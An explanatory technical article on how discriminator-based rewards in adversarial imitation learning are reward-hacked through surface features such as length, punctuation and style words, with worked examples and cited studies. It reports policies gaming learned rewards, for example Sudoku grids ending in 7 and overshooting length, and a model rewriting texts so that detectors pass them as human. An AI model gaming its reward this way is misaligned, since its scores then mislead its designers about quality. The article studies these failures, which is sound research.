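# Reward Hacking by Learned Discriminators in Imitation Learning: When the Reward Tracks Surface Features Instead of Meaning

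## How a discriminator turns demonstrations into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains a model from examples of an expert's work when nobody has a formula for scoring that work. It uses two models, a policy and a discriminator. The policy is the model engineers want to train, and it produces outputs such as paragraphs, programs, or robot movements. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's outputs from the policy's. Its score is the policy's reward, which is higher when the discriminator classifies an output as more like the expert's.

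But outputs can look alike in many ways. If the expert's replies happen to be longer than the policy's, a classifier can separate the two by length alone, and the reward then favors longer replies. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

### Policies, demonstrations and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) treats this as a series of decisions. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. A demonstration is an output, or a sequence of actions, from the expert the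 policy should imitate. The expert may be a person or a stronger model.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to each token the expert wrote, given the expert's earlier tokens. SFT takes little compute and is stable. But during training the model only continues the expert's text, while in use it continues its own. A small mistake leads to text unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely, and the risk grows with length. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in story writing. SFT on human stories lowered the model's win rate against human stories, because its stories lost coherence and started repeating themselves.

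Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on its own outputs and gets a number, the reward, for each. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from a verifier, an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis have no such check, and that human preference ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Demonstrations are often plentiful in these fields (their example is highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange), so one might try to extract a reward from them.

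Another reason to use a learned reward is to train models that reason before they answer. A dataset usually contains the expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. To raise the probability of that answer directly, SFT would have to sum the probabilities over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is not feasible. A reward on the final answer lets the policy find its own reasoning.

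### The training loop

The two-model arrangement goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who used it to generate images. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried it over to the imitation of behaviour, and their loop is still the template:

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs.
2. The discriminator trains on a mix of demonstrations and policy outputs, with a source label on each: 1 for the expert, 0 for the policy. Write D for the probability it gives to "expert". The training loss, cross-entropy, charges −log D for a demonstration and −log(1−D) for a policy output, so confident mistakes are costly. A demonstration with D = 0.99 costs 0.01; one with D = 0.01 costs 4.6.
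3. The discriminator scores the policy's outputs, and a fixed formula turns each score into a reward.
4. A policy-gradient step changes the policy's weights so that outputs with above-average reward become more probable and the rest less so.
5. The loop returns to step 1 with the changed policy.

Step 4 needs reinforcement learning because sampling a token is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass back through it from the discriminator's score. Instead, the algorithm uses the score as a reward and makes high-scoring samples more likely.

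Ho and Ermon reverse these labels, so D near 1 means "policy", and they train the policy to minimise log D. Later papers mostly put the expert at 1. In tests on nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, their policy matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, never passed 60 per cent on that task, but it needed less data on another, a simple reaching arm.

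For language models, researchers usually simplify the problem as *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) does, treating the prompt as the situation and the whole output as one action with one reward. The discriminator is often a language model too. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) start it from the policy's own weights and add a layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. They update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group average.

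### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the discriminator could represent any function and had unlimited data, half of it from each source. Its ideal score then has a simple form. Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the expert gives output y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability that the policy does. Each output contributes

ρ log D + π log(1−D)

to the quantity that the discriminator maximises. The derivative with respect to D is ρ/D − π/(1−D), and setting it to zero gives

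D* = ρ / (ρ + π).

An optimal discriminator's score for an output is the expert's probability of writing it divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for their image generators, and the same proof applies here. If the expert writes an output with probability 0.02 and the policy writes it with probability 0.01, its score is 0.02/0.03, or 2/3. Probabilities of two in a billion and one in a billion would also give 2/3, because the score depends only on the ratio between them. An output that the expert and the policy are equally likely to write scores 1/2.

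Some recent systems instead train the discriminator on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the expert and one from the policy, and it learns to score the expert's higher. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) proves that the ideal score is then log(ρ/π) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where ρ and π are the expert's and the policy's probabilities of giving the answer. GRPO cancels the constant when it subtracts the group's average score. In the paper's worked example, the expert gives replies of type A 80 per cent of the time and type B 20 per cent, and the policy does the reverse. Up to the constant, A scores log 4 and B scores −log 4, so the type that the policy underproduces scores about 2.77 higher.

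### Three reward formulas

The three usual ways to turn D into a reward are log D, −log(1−D), and their sum, log D − log(1−D), which is the log-odds. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) lists all three among its options and identifies −log(1−D) as Ho and Ermon's original choice. With the ideal discriminator, the log-odds equals log(ρ/π). The values below are computed from these formulas using natural logarithms.

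| Expert probability ÷ policy probability | D* | log D | −log(1−D) | log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −2.40 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 |

All three rank outputs identically, but they differ in where the gaps between rewards are large. Log D varies most at the top of the table, among outputs that the policy produces too often, so it mainly pushes the policy to stop producing them. With −log(1−D), the policy is mainly pushed to do more of what the expert does and it does not. The log-odds treats both sides alike. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) also describes it this way.

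The sign of the reward matters too, at least in robotics, where the policy collects a reward at every step and an episode can end early. If the reward is −log(1−D), which is always positive, the policy gains just by keeping the episode going, whereas log D is always negative and rewards ending it soon. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the log-odds for this reason, since they can be positive or negative. A language model that gets one reward for a whole output does not accumulate reward with each token, so this bias towards length does not arise, and any preference for long replies has to come from the discriminator's scores.

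Damani and colleagues use D itself as the reward. They multiply it by the verifier's result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a negative reward would penalise the policy for being correct.

Whichever formula the designer picks, training pushes the policy to match the expert's distribution. This is easiest to see with the log-odds reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the ideal log-odds reward is the sum of π log(ρ/π), which is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to ρ. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the average reward is highest when the policy matches the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon's formula leads to a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the same minimum. During training, an output that the policy produces too rarely earns a high reward, so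 the policy produces it more often. The discriminator then trains on the new outputs, and the advantage shrinks. At a perfect match, D is 1/2 everywhere, so all outputs earn the same reward and, in theory, nothing remains to exploit. The policy is therefore trained to reproduce the expert's full range of behaviour, including weak outputs, in the proportions in which the expert produces them.

### AUC and the KL penalty

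Real discriminators fall short of the ideal, and researchers often use the AUC (area under the ROC curve) to measure how well one separates demonstrations from policy outputs. The AUC is the probability that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random policy output. Suppose two demonstrations score 0.9 and 0.6 and two policy outputs score 0.7 and 0.2. The demonstration scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and below 0.5 the policy outputs tend to score higher than the demonstrations. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for D, log D and the log-odds.

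The KL penalty is a brake on the policy. Most systems for language models do not maximise the reward alone. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before the adversarial phase, and β sets the strength. If the policy has come to give some output four times the probability that the reference gives it, each time it produces that output the penalty counts log 4, or about 1.39, times β. The penalty uses the same divergence as before with a different partner: the reward draws the policy towards the expert, and the penalty holds it near its starting point. Ho and Ermon's algorithm has a related safeguard that limits each update relative to the policy just before it, but many small permitted steps can still add up to a long journey. The penalty always measures from the same place.

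How strongly the penalty restrains the policy depends on β. For a fixed reward r, Cai and colleagues give the best policy under the penalty as the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely and one receives one more unit of reward, the best policy produces that output 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. Damani and colleagues set β to 0.001 for stories and dropped the penalty in their two other tasks. A training run of ordinary length stops well before it reaches the optimum, but a penalty this small does little to stop a policy from following a faulty reward.

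### Uses on language models, and what the labels record

Researchers currently use discriminators to train language models in three ways. The first is imitation without a verifier. Cai and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry, using a critic that compares the policy's answer with the expert's to produce the reward. The second is distillation from a closed model, whose owner sells access to its text but keeps its token probabilities private. Chi and colleagues used this method to train small open models to resemble OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The third adds a reward for human-likeness to a verifier's reward. In the bug-fixing experiments of Damani and colleagues, a repair earns reward only if it passes the tests, and earns more if it looks like a human programmer's edit.

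In each case the discriminator's training labels record who produced an output, but the designer cares how good it is. The score ρ/(ρ+π) depends only on how often the expert and the policy produce an output, not on its quality. A mediocre reply that the expert writes twice as often as the policy scores 2/3, and an excellent one that the expert would never write scores 0. The score reflects quality to the extent that the expert's outputs differ from the policy's by being better.

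In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained discriminators that were better at telling which model wrote a reply than at picking the better reply. The discriminators, one for replies to adults and one for replies to children, learned to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from the outputs of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out examples, their AUCs were 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. The smaller model then wrote sixteen replies to each prompt, and a judge model compared the discriminator's choice with another of the sixteen picked at random. Excluding ties, the discriminator's choice won 54.1 per cent of the time for adults, which is within the range of chance, and 62.7 per cent for children. Wiliński and colleagues think the sixteen replies may have been too alike for selection to help much, and that may well be part of the explanation.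 But the discriminator had been trained to tell two models apart, and all sixteen replies came from the same one.

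## What counts as a surface feature, and when rewarding one is a fault

A surface feature is a property of an output that can change without affecting the output's meaning or correctness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts four that learned rewards can favour: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. *SurfacePrint* (2026) reduces a text to 97 numbers describing its punctuation, Markdown layout, whitespace and the formatting of code and formulas, and trains a classifier on them to recognise text written by language models. Whitespace helps because models often place line breaks more consistently than people do. A classifier can therefore learn something about who wrote a text from numbers that carry almost no information about its meaning.

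### Two tests

To check whether a reward depends on the surface, researchers can score an output and two edited copies of it, one that changes only the surface and one that corrupts only the meaning. If the reward changes for the first copy but not for the second, it tracks the surface.

Suppose a discriminator gives 0.90 to a correct, bulleted explanation of why the sky is blue. It gives 0.35 to the same explanation written as a plain paragraph, and 0.88 to a bulleted version that blames reflections from the sea. Removing the bullets lowered the score by 0.55, while making the explanation false lowered it by only 0.02. Both edits are needed to test what the reward depends on. If the reward drops after either edit, it depends on both form and meaning, so a correct explanation can still be penalized for its formatting. If neither edit changes the reward, it may depend on a surface feature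 that both edits left intact.

Researchers developed these tests on reward models that learn from judgements of quality, but the tests need only outputs and scores, so they also work on discriminators. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations, such as putting spaces around every punctuation mark, to a standard benchmark for reward models. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct answer was always in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always followed the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut a model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. *DynaCF* (2026) scores a model's sensitivity to surface changes. It measures how far the score gap between a preferred and a rejected reply shifts when a rewrite neutralises the preferred reply's formatting, wordiness or tone, and it adds a penalty if the preference flips.

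Testing a reward model on inputs with corrupted meaning can expose a fault that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, but deliberately labelled a few invalid grids as valid. These made up 0.05 per cent of the data and were the only grids in it that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of test grids, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. When they trained a policy with the classifier as its reward, about 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 per cent were valid. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered numbers and removed parts of questions and solutions in reasoning problems. It concluded that current reward models evaluate logical structure rather than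 correctness.

It is hard to make an edit that changes only one property of a text. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues note that putting quotation marks around a reply keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a lower score might be fair. They therefore make the same edit to both replies in a pair and check only whether the ranking changes. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports the same difficulty with the edits it used to study a model's internal comparisons. Rewrites that preserved meaning sometimes had a larger effect than edits that changed it, and the edits mixed surface changes with changes in meaning. One pair of edited copies is therefore weak evidence, and a convincing test needs many pairs.

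### Overshoot, empty matching and saturation

The tests evaluate a reward at one moment. Training against a reward that tracks surface features can fail in different ways that are easy to confuse.

Overshoot occurs when the policy pushes the feature beyond the expert's level. Suppose the expert's replies average 500 words and the policy's 300, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 100. The ideal log-odds score for a reply of ℓ words is then 0.02 × (ℓ − 400). That gives −2 at 300 words, 2 at 500 and 8 at 800, although the expert hardly ever writes 800 words. The score keeps rising because the policy wrote 800-word replies even more rarely than the expert did when the discriminator last trained on its outputs. Unless someone refits the discriminator, the policy gains by growing well past 500 words. How much it gains depends on the reward formula, since the log-odds reward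 rises by 6 from 500 to 800 words and log D rises by only 0.13.

Wiliński and colleagues measured overshoot in reply length with a frozen discriminator. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar overshoot in a simulated feeding robot trained with a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts. Most attempts in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, so it kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. This reward had been 97.6 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons.

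Empty matching is harder to notice. The policy reaches the expert's level of the surface feature and goes no further. If the discriminator used only length, the policy now writes replies of the right length that are no better than before, and the discriminator scores them the same as the expert's. The AUC is 0.5, as it would be after perfect imitation, so distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of quality, such as a verifier. In bug fixing, Damani and colleagues found that training on the discriminator's reward alone produced small, human-sized edits but did not improve accuracy.

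A discriminator saturates when a surface feature separates the policy's outputs from the demonstrations so well that all the outputs score nearly the same. Suppose every demonstration has curly quotation marks and the policy writes only straight ones. The discriminator can then give every policy output about 0.001. The loss on each is also about 0.001, so further training barely changes the discriminator. If D is the reward, a good reply might get 0.0012 and a bad one 0.0010, which is almost no difference. The policy also doesn't learn to write curly quotation marks, because none of its outputs has them and so none is rewarded for them. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within the group, which would magnify these tiny differences along with any noise in them. Damani and colleagues omit that step. They also update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below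 80 per cent, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

| Failure | The feature in the policy's outputs | AUC of the current discriminator | Rewards for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Beyond the expert's level | Can fall below 0.5 | Rise with the feature |
| Empty matching | At the expert's level | Near 0.5 | Nearly equal, or unrelated to meaning |
| Saturation | Still clearly unlike the expert's | Near 1 | Nearly equal |

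### When the reward's sign sets the length

In robotics, episodes can also grow too long because the reward −log(1−D) is positive at every step, whatever the discriminator has learned. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

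Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps of both policies, so the ideal D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 in natural logarithms. The final move to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the other policy's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The backward move never occurs in the demonstrations and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 (each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before), the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour earns more, even though the discriminator correctly classifies its backward move as unlike the expert, because it makes the move from 1 to 2 twice and is rewarded each time. At these rewards, the expert's route would earn more only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

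The effect is clearest with a discriminator that has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action and trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Every step earned the same positive reward, so the policy only had to keep the episode going. It reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, and beat behavioural cloning. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. A useful check is therefore to replace the discriminator with a constant. If episodes still grow longer, the sign of the reward is enough to explain it.

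A reward of log D has the opposite bias, toward ending episodes early. A policy that matches the expert perfectly still gets log(1/2), or −0.69, at every step, which adds up to −69 over 100 steps before discounting. A robot can therefore score higher by falling over early, provided the rewards during the fall aren't too negative.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that the log-odds let a policy overcome both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree because the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy actions early in training, so most log-odds are negative and the policy learns to end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) partly reconciles the two positions. Its argument for the log-odds assumes that the discriminator gives expert actions a positive reward and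 all others a negative one, but it warns that heavy penalties can drive a policy to end an episode without finishing the task. A policy rarely produces expert actions early in training, so the penalties are likely to outweigh the positive rewards at first.

Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to most implementations implicitly setting the reward to zero after an episode ends. They instead treat the end as a state that goes on forever and have the discriminator score it like any other state. With this change, stopping earns a high reward only if the expert also stops there.

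### Hard cases

Some surface features are worth rewarding. One is the size of a bug fix, which can vary a great deal while the program still works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that a one-line change repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where each came from. In 94.8 per cent of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the smaller excess edit easier to review. A reward for small edits would fail both tests above, since it would drop when a correct fix rewrites a lot of code and stay high when a small change breaks the program. It would still be worth having if combined with a verifier. The study excludes restructuring and new features because large rewrites are intentional there, and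 the same reward would be a fault.

In poetry the surface is part of the work. If removing a poem's line breaks lowers a discriminator's score, the tests count that as dependence on the surface, but a designer who wants poems also wants line breaks. *Isometric Lineation in English Texts* argues that writing in lines also affects the wording, because it disrupts a writer's syntax and pushes them towards shorter words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) compared about 5,700 poems by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 3,700 from two poetry collections, and found the models' poems much more uniform, with a tendency towards four-line stanzas. A discriminator that used this difference would push the policy to vary its stanzas, which may be what the designer wants. It is less clear whether a discriminator should reward unusual spacing. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with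 Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) notes that human poets depart from standard spacing both deliberately and by accident, whereas language models mostly follow the rules. The source label doesn't distinguish an artistic gap from a typing error.

Length is hard to classify as a surface feature because a longer reply may contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often prefer detailed answers, and questions whether a reward should have no correlation with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods for weakening this correlation more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply.

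Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set a better target, that length should not affect the reward when correctness is fixed. For school mathematics questions, they collected correct answers averaging 171 words, padded versions of those answers averaging 477, and incorrect answers averaging 184. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often with and without padding. An older model did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct ones once they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for wordiness, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The same approach would work for completeness. If padding an answer without changing its content raises the reward, the gain comes from length itself.

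Suppose an expert is always right and never uses semicolons, while the policy is right half the time and uses semicolons in 80 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. Counting ties as half, a classifier that checks only for semicolons has an AUC of 0.90, and one that checks only correctness has 0.75. Semicolons therefore separate the two sources better than correctness does. An ideal discriminator would use both, giving 0.91 to correct answers without semicolons and 0 to everything else, so a correct answer with a semicolon would earn no more than a wrong one. The training labels would be the same whether the demonstrations came from a publisher that bans semicolons or from a tutor who just happens not to use them. In the publisher's case, the designer may want semicolons gone, but hardly by scoring correct answers that contain them as low as wrong ones. In the tutor's case, any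 penalty for semicolons is a fault.

The semicolon example is hypothetical, but Pang and colleagues measured a punctuation cue in a reward learned from experts' marks on translation errors, not from source labels. The experts had marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses ("...") as free of error, so the reward for writing one was close to its maximum. During training, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Translation quality did not improve. The policy never scored above 21.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while ordinary supervised training scored 23.1.

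Whether a feature is superficial depends on what the output is for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training a reward model. It separates the properties that determine an answer's quality for a given question from those that merely accompany good answers. To teach the model to ignore irrelevant differences, the method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Even if one answer originally won because it was more accurate or clearer, that advantage no longer matters, because neither answer addresses the new question. Source labels would stay the same when the question changed, with a 1 for the expert's answer and a 0 for the policy's.

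## Why a classifier finds punctuation and word counts before meaning

A discriminator trained on source labels can use any difference between the expert's outputs and the policy's. Differences in punctuation and common words are among the easiest to use. Both occur throughout a text, so a slight difference in how often the two sources use them adds up to strong evidence, and counting them takes no knowledge of the subject.

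### A worked example with semicolons

Suppose the expert writes one semicolon per 100 tokens and the policy writes two. Each token is a semicolon with that fixed probability, whatever the tokens around it. A discriminator that only counts semicolons then separates the two sources this well:

| Length in tokens | Expert's average count | Policy's average count | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
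| 400 | 4 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 0.995 |

The gap between the average counts grows in proportion to the reply's length, but the random variation around each average grows only with the square root of the length. Making a reply four times as long therefore doubles the gap relative to the variation.

The ideal score follows from the same two rates. Each semicolon multiplies the odds in favour of the expert by 0.01/0.02, and every other token multiplies them by 0.99/0.98. For a reply of 1,000 tokens with k semicolons, the log-odds are

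k log(0.01/0.02) + (1000 − k) log(0.99/0.98) = 10.15 − 0.703k.

A reply with the policy's usual 20 semicolons gets log-odds of −3.9 (D = 0.02), while one with the expert's usual 10 gets +3.1 (D = 0.96). A reply with no semicolons scores higher still, at +10.2, even though the expert writes 1,000 tokens without one only about four times in 100,000.

Now suppose the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the policy 60 per cent, independently of their semicolon use. An ideal discriminator adds log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to its score for a correct answer and log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, for a wrong one. Fixing a wrong answer therefore raises the score by 1.79, about as much as deleting two and a half semicolons, so the policy gains more by deleting three. Correctness is also a single fact about the whole reply, so a longer reply does not make it stronger evidence.

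If the designer freezes this score and trains the policy on it, each semicolon lowers the score by 0.703, so the best policy writes none. Its replies score +10.2, higher than nearly everything the expert writes, and the AUC drops almost to 0. As with length, the gain depends on the reward formula. Going from ten semicolons to none raises the reward by 7.0 under the log-odds but by only 0.04 under log D.

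Refitting the classifier reverses the cue. If the policy now writes one semicolon per 1,000 tokens, the new log-odds are −9.05 + 2.31k, so semicolons now indicate the expert and each one the policy adds raises the reward. But if the policy has stopped writing semicolons completely, none of its samples can earn that reward, as in the example of the curly quotation marks.

Real writers are less regular than this. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in eight published essays and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words. An essayist who likes dashes keeps using them, so a longer text by that writer doesn't move toward the human average, and separation grows more slowly with length than in the table. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) shows the same limit with words that express obligation, reporting 23.6 per 10,000 words in human documents and 14.1 in AI documents. Humans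 used more in all ten subject areas, yet the rate separated individual documents only weakly. A classifier can, however, add up dozens of weak cues. The semicolon example probably fits distillation from a single model better than imitation of many human writers, since one model's habits should vary less.

### How far human and model text differ

The largest measurements of vocabulary come from scientific abstracts. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used more than 14 million biomedical abstracts and predicted word frequencies for 2024 by extrapolating from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024 they were almost all style words, of which there were 319, two thirds of them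 verbs. These style words are good candidates for surface features because the same finding can usually be stated without them.

The frequency of common words shifted as well. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found "these" in 50 per cent of abstracts from December 2025, against an expected 33 per cent. The increase in that one word implies that at least a quarter of the abstracts were written with help from a language model. By combining many marker words and reading full papers, they arrived at 89 per cent. Length affected the estimates, as it does with the semicolons. The estimate was 54 per cent for whole Methods sections and 32 per cent for random 255-word excerpts from them. A long section has more room for marker words to appear, though it also gives authors more places to use the model.

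*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts the affected vocabulary at slightly over a thousand words out of tens of millions of distinct ones, and finds practically no effect in mathematical writing. However, a discriminator needs only a few reliable words, so the small number of affected words does little to stop it from relying on them.

These cues also go out of date. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked abstracts from the publisher MDPI. "Crucial" appeared in 3.3 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 9.9 per cent in 2024, then fell to 7.9 per cent. "Enhance" kept rising, from 3.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent in 2025, while "thus" nearly halved. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) counted 14 such cues, including fewer uses of "we" and more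 hyphens, separately for two versions of a model. A policy also changes during training, so the words that identified its output at the start may be useless later.

Punctuation differs just as clearly, but the direction of the difference depends on the model. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9.1, and Meta's Llama models wrote none. The human essays averaged 3.2. A discriminator with GPT-4.1 as the expert and Llama as the policy could therefore learn to reward em dashes, or to penalise them if the roles were reversed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that GPT-4o used far fewer em dashes and semicolons than journalists, and that models from 2025 used a narrower range of punctuation than earlier ones. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey,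 describes a similar narrowing toward commas and full stops. In persuasive writing, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found more commas and dashes in AI text and more function words (such as "the" and "of") in human text.

These differences can be measured with the subject held fairly constant. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 paragraphs from research papers. Punctuation was among the strongest predictors of which version was which, with more brackets in the originals and more commas in the rewrites. Some of the missing brackets may reflect lost content, though, because GPT-3.5 often deleted references when it polished a paragraph.

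*SV-Detect* (2026) trained a classifier only on counts of text patterns. It reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark of human and AI text and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. A detector that also used a language model's internal states did better, so the counts capture only part of the difference between human and AI text.

### What a trained classifier uses

A difference between two bodies of text doesn't prove that a neural classifier relies on it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside one. They trained a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to tell human peer reviews from AI-written ones. A sparse autoencoder then broke down its internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a single recognisable thing. Another model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only those whose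 descriptions predicted well when the feature would be active. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on the features that remained. Several of the most influential were single words or punctuation marks:

| What the feature responds to | Human reviews containing it | AI reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems", giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
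| A closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar mark | 45,779 | 30 |
| An opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |

Switching off the "thorough" feature moved the log-odds by 0.99 on average, and switching off the closing-bracket feature moved them by 0.75 in the other direction. Dugan and colleagues also had a model rewrite reviews to remove one feature at a time. The score moved in the predicted direction for 99 per cent of the features, compared with 73 per cent on a more varied collection of texts.

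Some influential features were closer to content, such as questions asking the paper's authors for more detail. The method also favours words and punctuation, because they are easier to predict from a short description than a quality such as sound reasoning. The rewriting test is stronger evidence. When a model received the list of active features and rewrote AI reviews and other texts in three rounds, 60 to 100 per cent of the texts passed as human. When it was simply asked to sound more human, at most 8.7 per cent passed.

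Dugan and colleagues are unsure whether cues like these should count as spurious, since a quirk that AI text shows in every context is fair evidence that an AI wrote it. That reasoning justifies using the cues in a detector but not in a reward, because a policy can stop writing "thorough" without becoming a better reviewer. The cues may also be unreliable for detection. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, compared classifiers across two collections of human and AI text. The features that best separated human from AI text within one collection were also the most sensitive to a change of subject, formatting or length.

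### Why training finds the simple cue first

In shortcut learning, a term from Geirhos and colleagues (2020), a model relies on an easy cue that happens to predict the label instead of learning what the designer intended. Deng and Yang (2024) connect this to reward hacking. If an irrelevant property, such as length in their example, closely tracks the labels, a model trained on them optimises that property. Semicolons could be such a property when the label records where a text came from.

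Neural networks tend to rely on the easier cue even when a harder one would work perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) built datasets in which a network could label every example correctly from either a simple feature or a complex one. After training, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time. Scrambling the simple feature cut the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex ones changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. The same networks could learn the complex features to 100 per cent accuracy, so they had the capacity to use them.

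Networks can prefer a simple cue even when it is the worse predictor. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied images in which fine texture predicts the class better than coarse variation does. Networks still learned from a few coarse components, and used the fine texture once those components were absent.

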